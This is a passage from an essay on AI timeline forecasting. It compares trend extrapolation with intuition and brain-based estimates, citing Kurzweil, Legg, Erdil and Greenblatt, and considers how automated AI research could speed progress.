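The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating quantitative trends has worked better than intuition alone. One striking failure of intuition is the researchers' median forecast of 2054 for solving a major mathematical problem. This only partly answers Erdil, who recommends reasoning from the brain rather than from intuition, and the AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain have done surprisingly well. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, which now looks far better than most expert opinion of the time. But even these forecasts needed a trend, since Kurzweil combined his estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law.

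Greenblatt's method avoids part of the objection, because by the time a forecaster can use it, AI's progress at research is itself a trend. Erdil's distrust of extrapolation beyond a few years still applies. He means calendar years, but an old trend becomes less reliable the more AI changes, and an automated company might make five years of progress in one. Five years of progress has previously produced abilities that few forecasters had anticipated.
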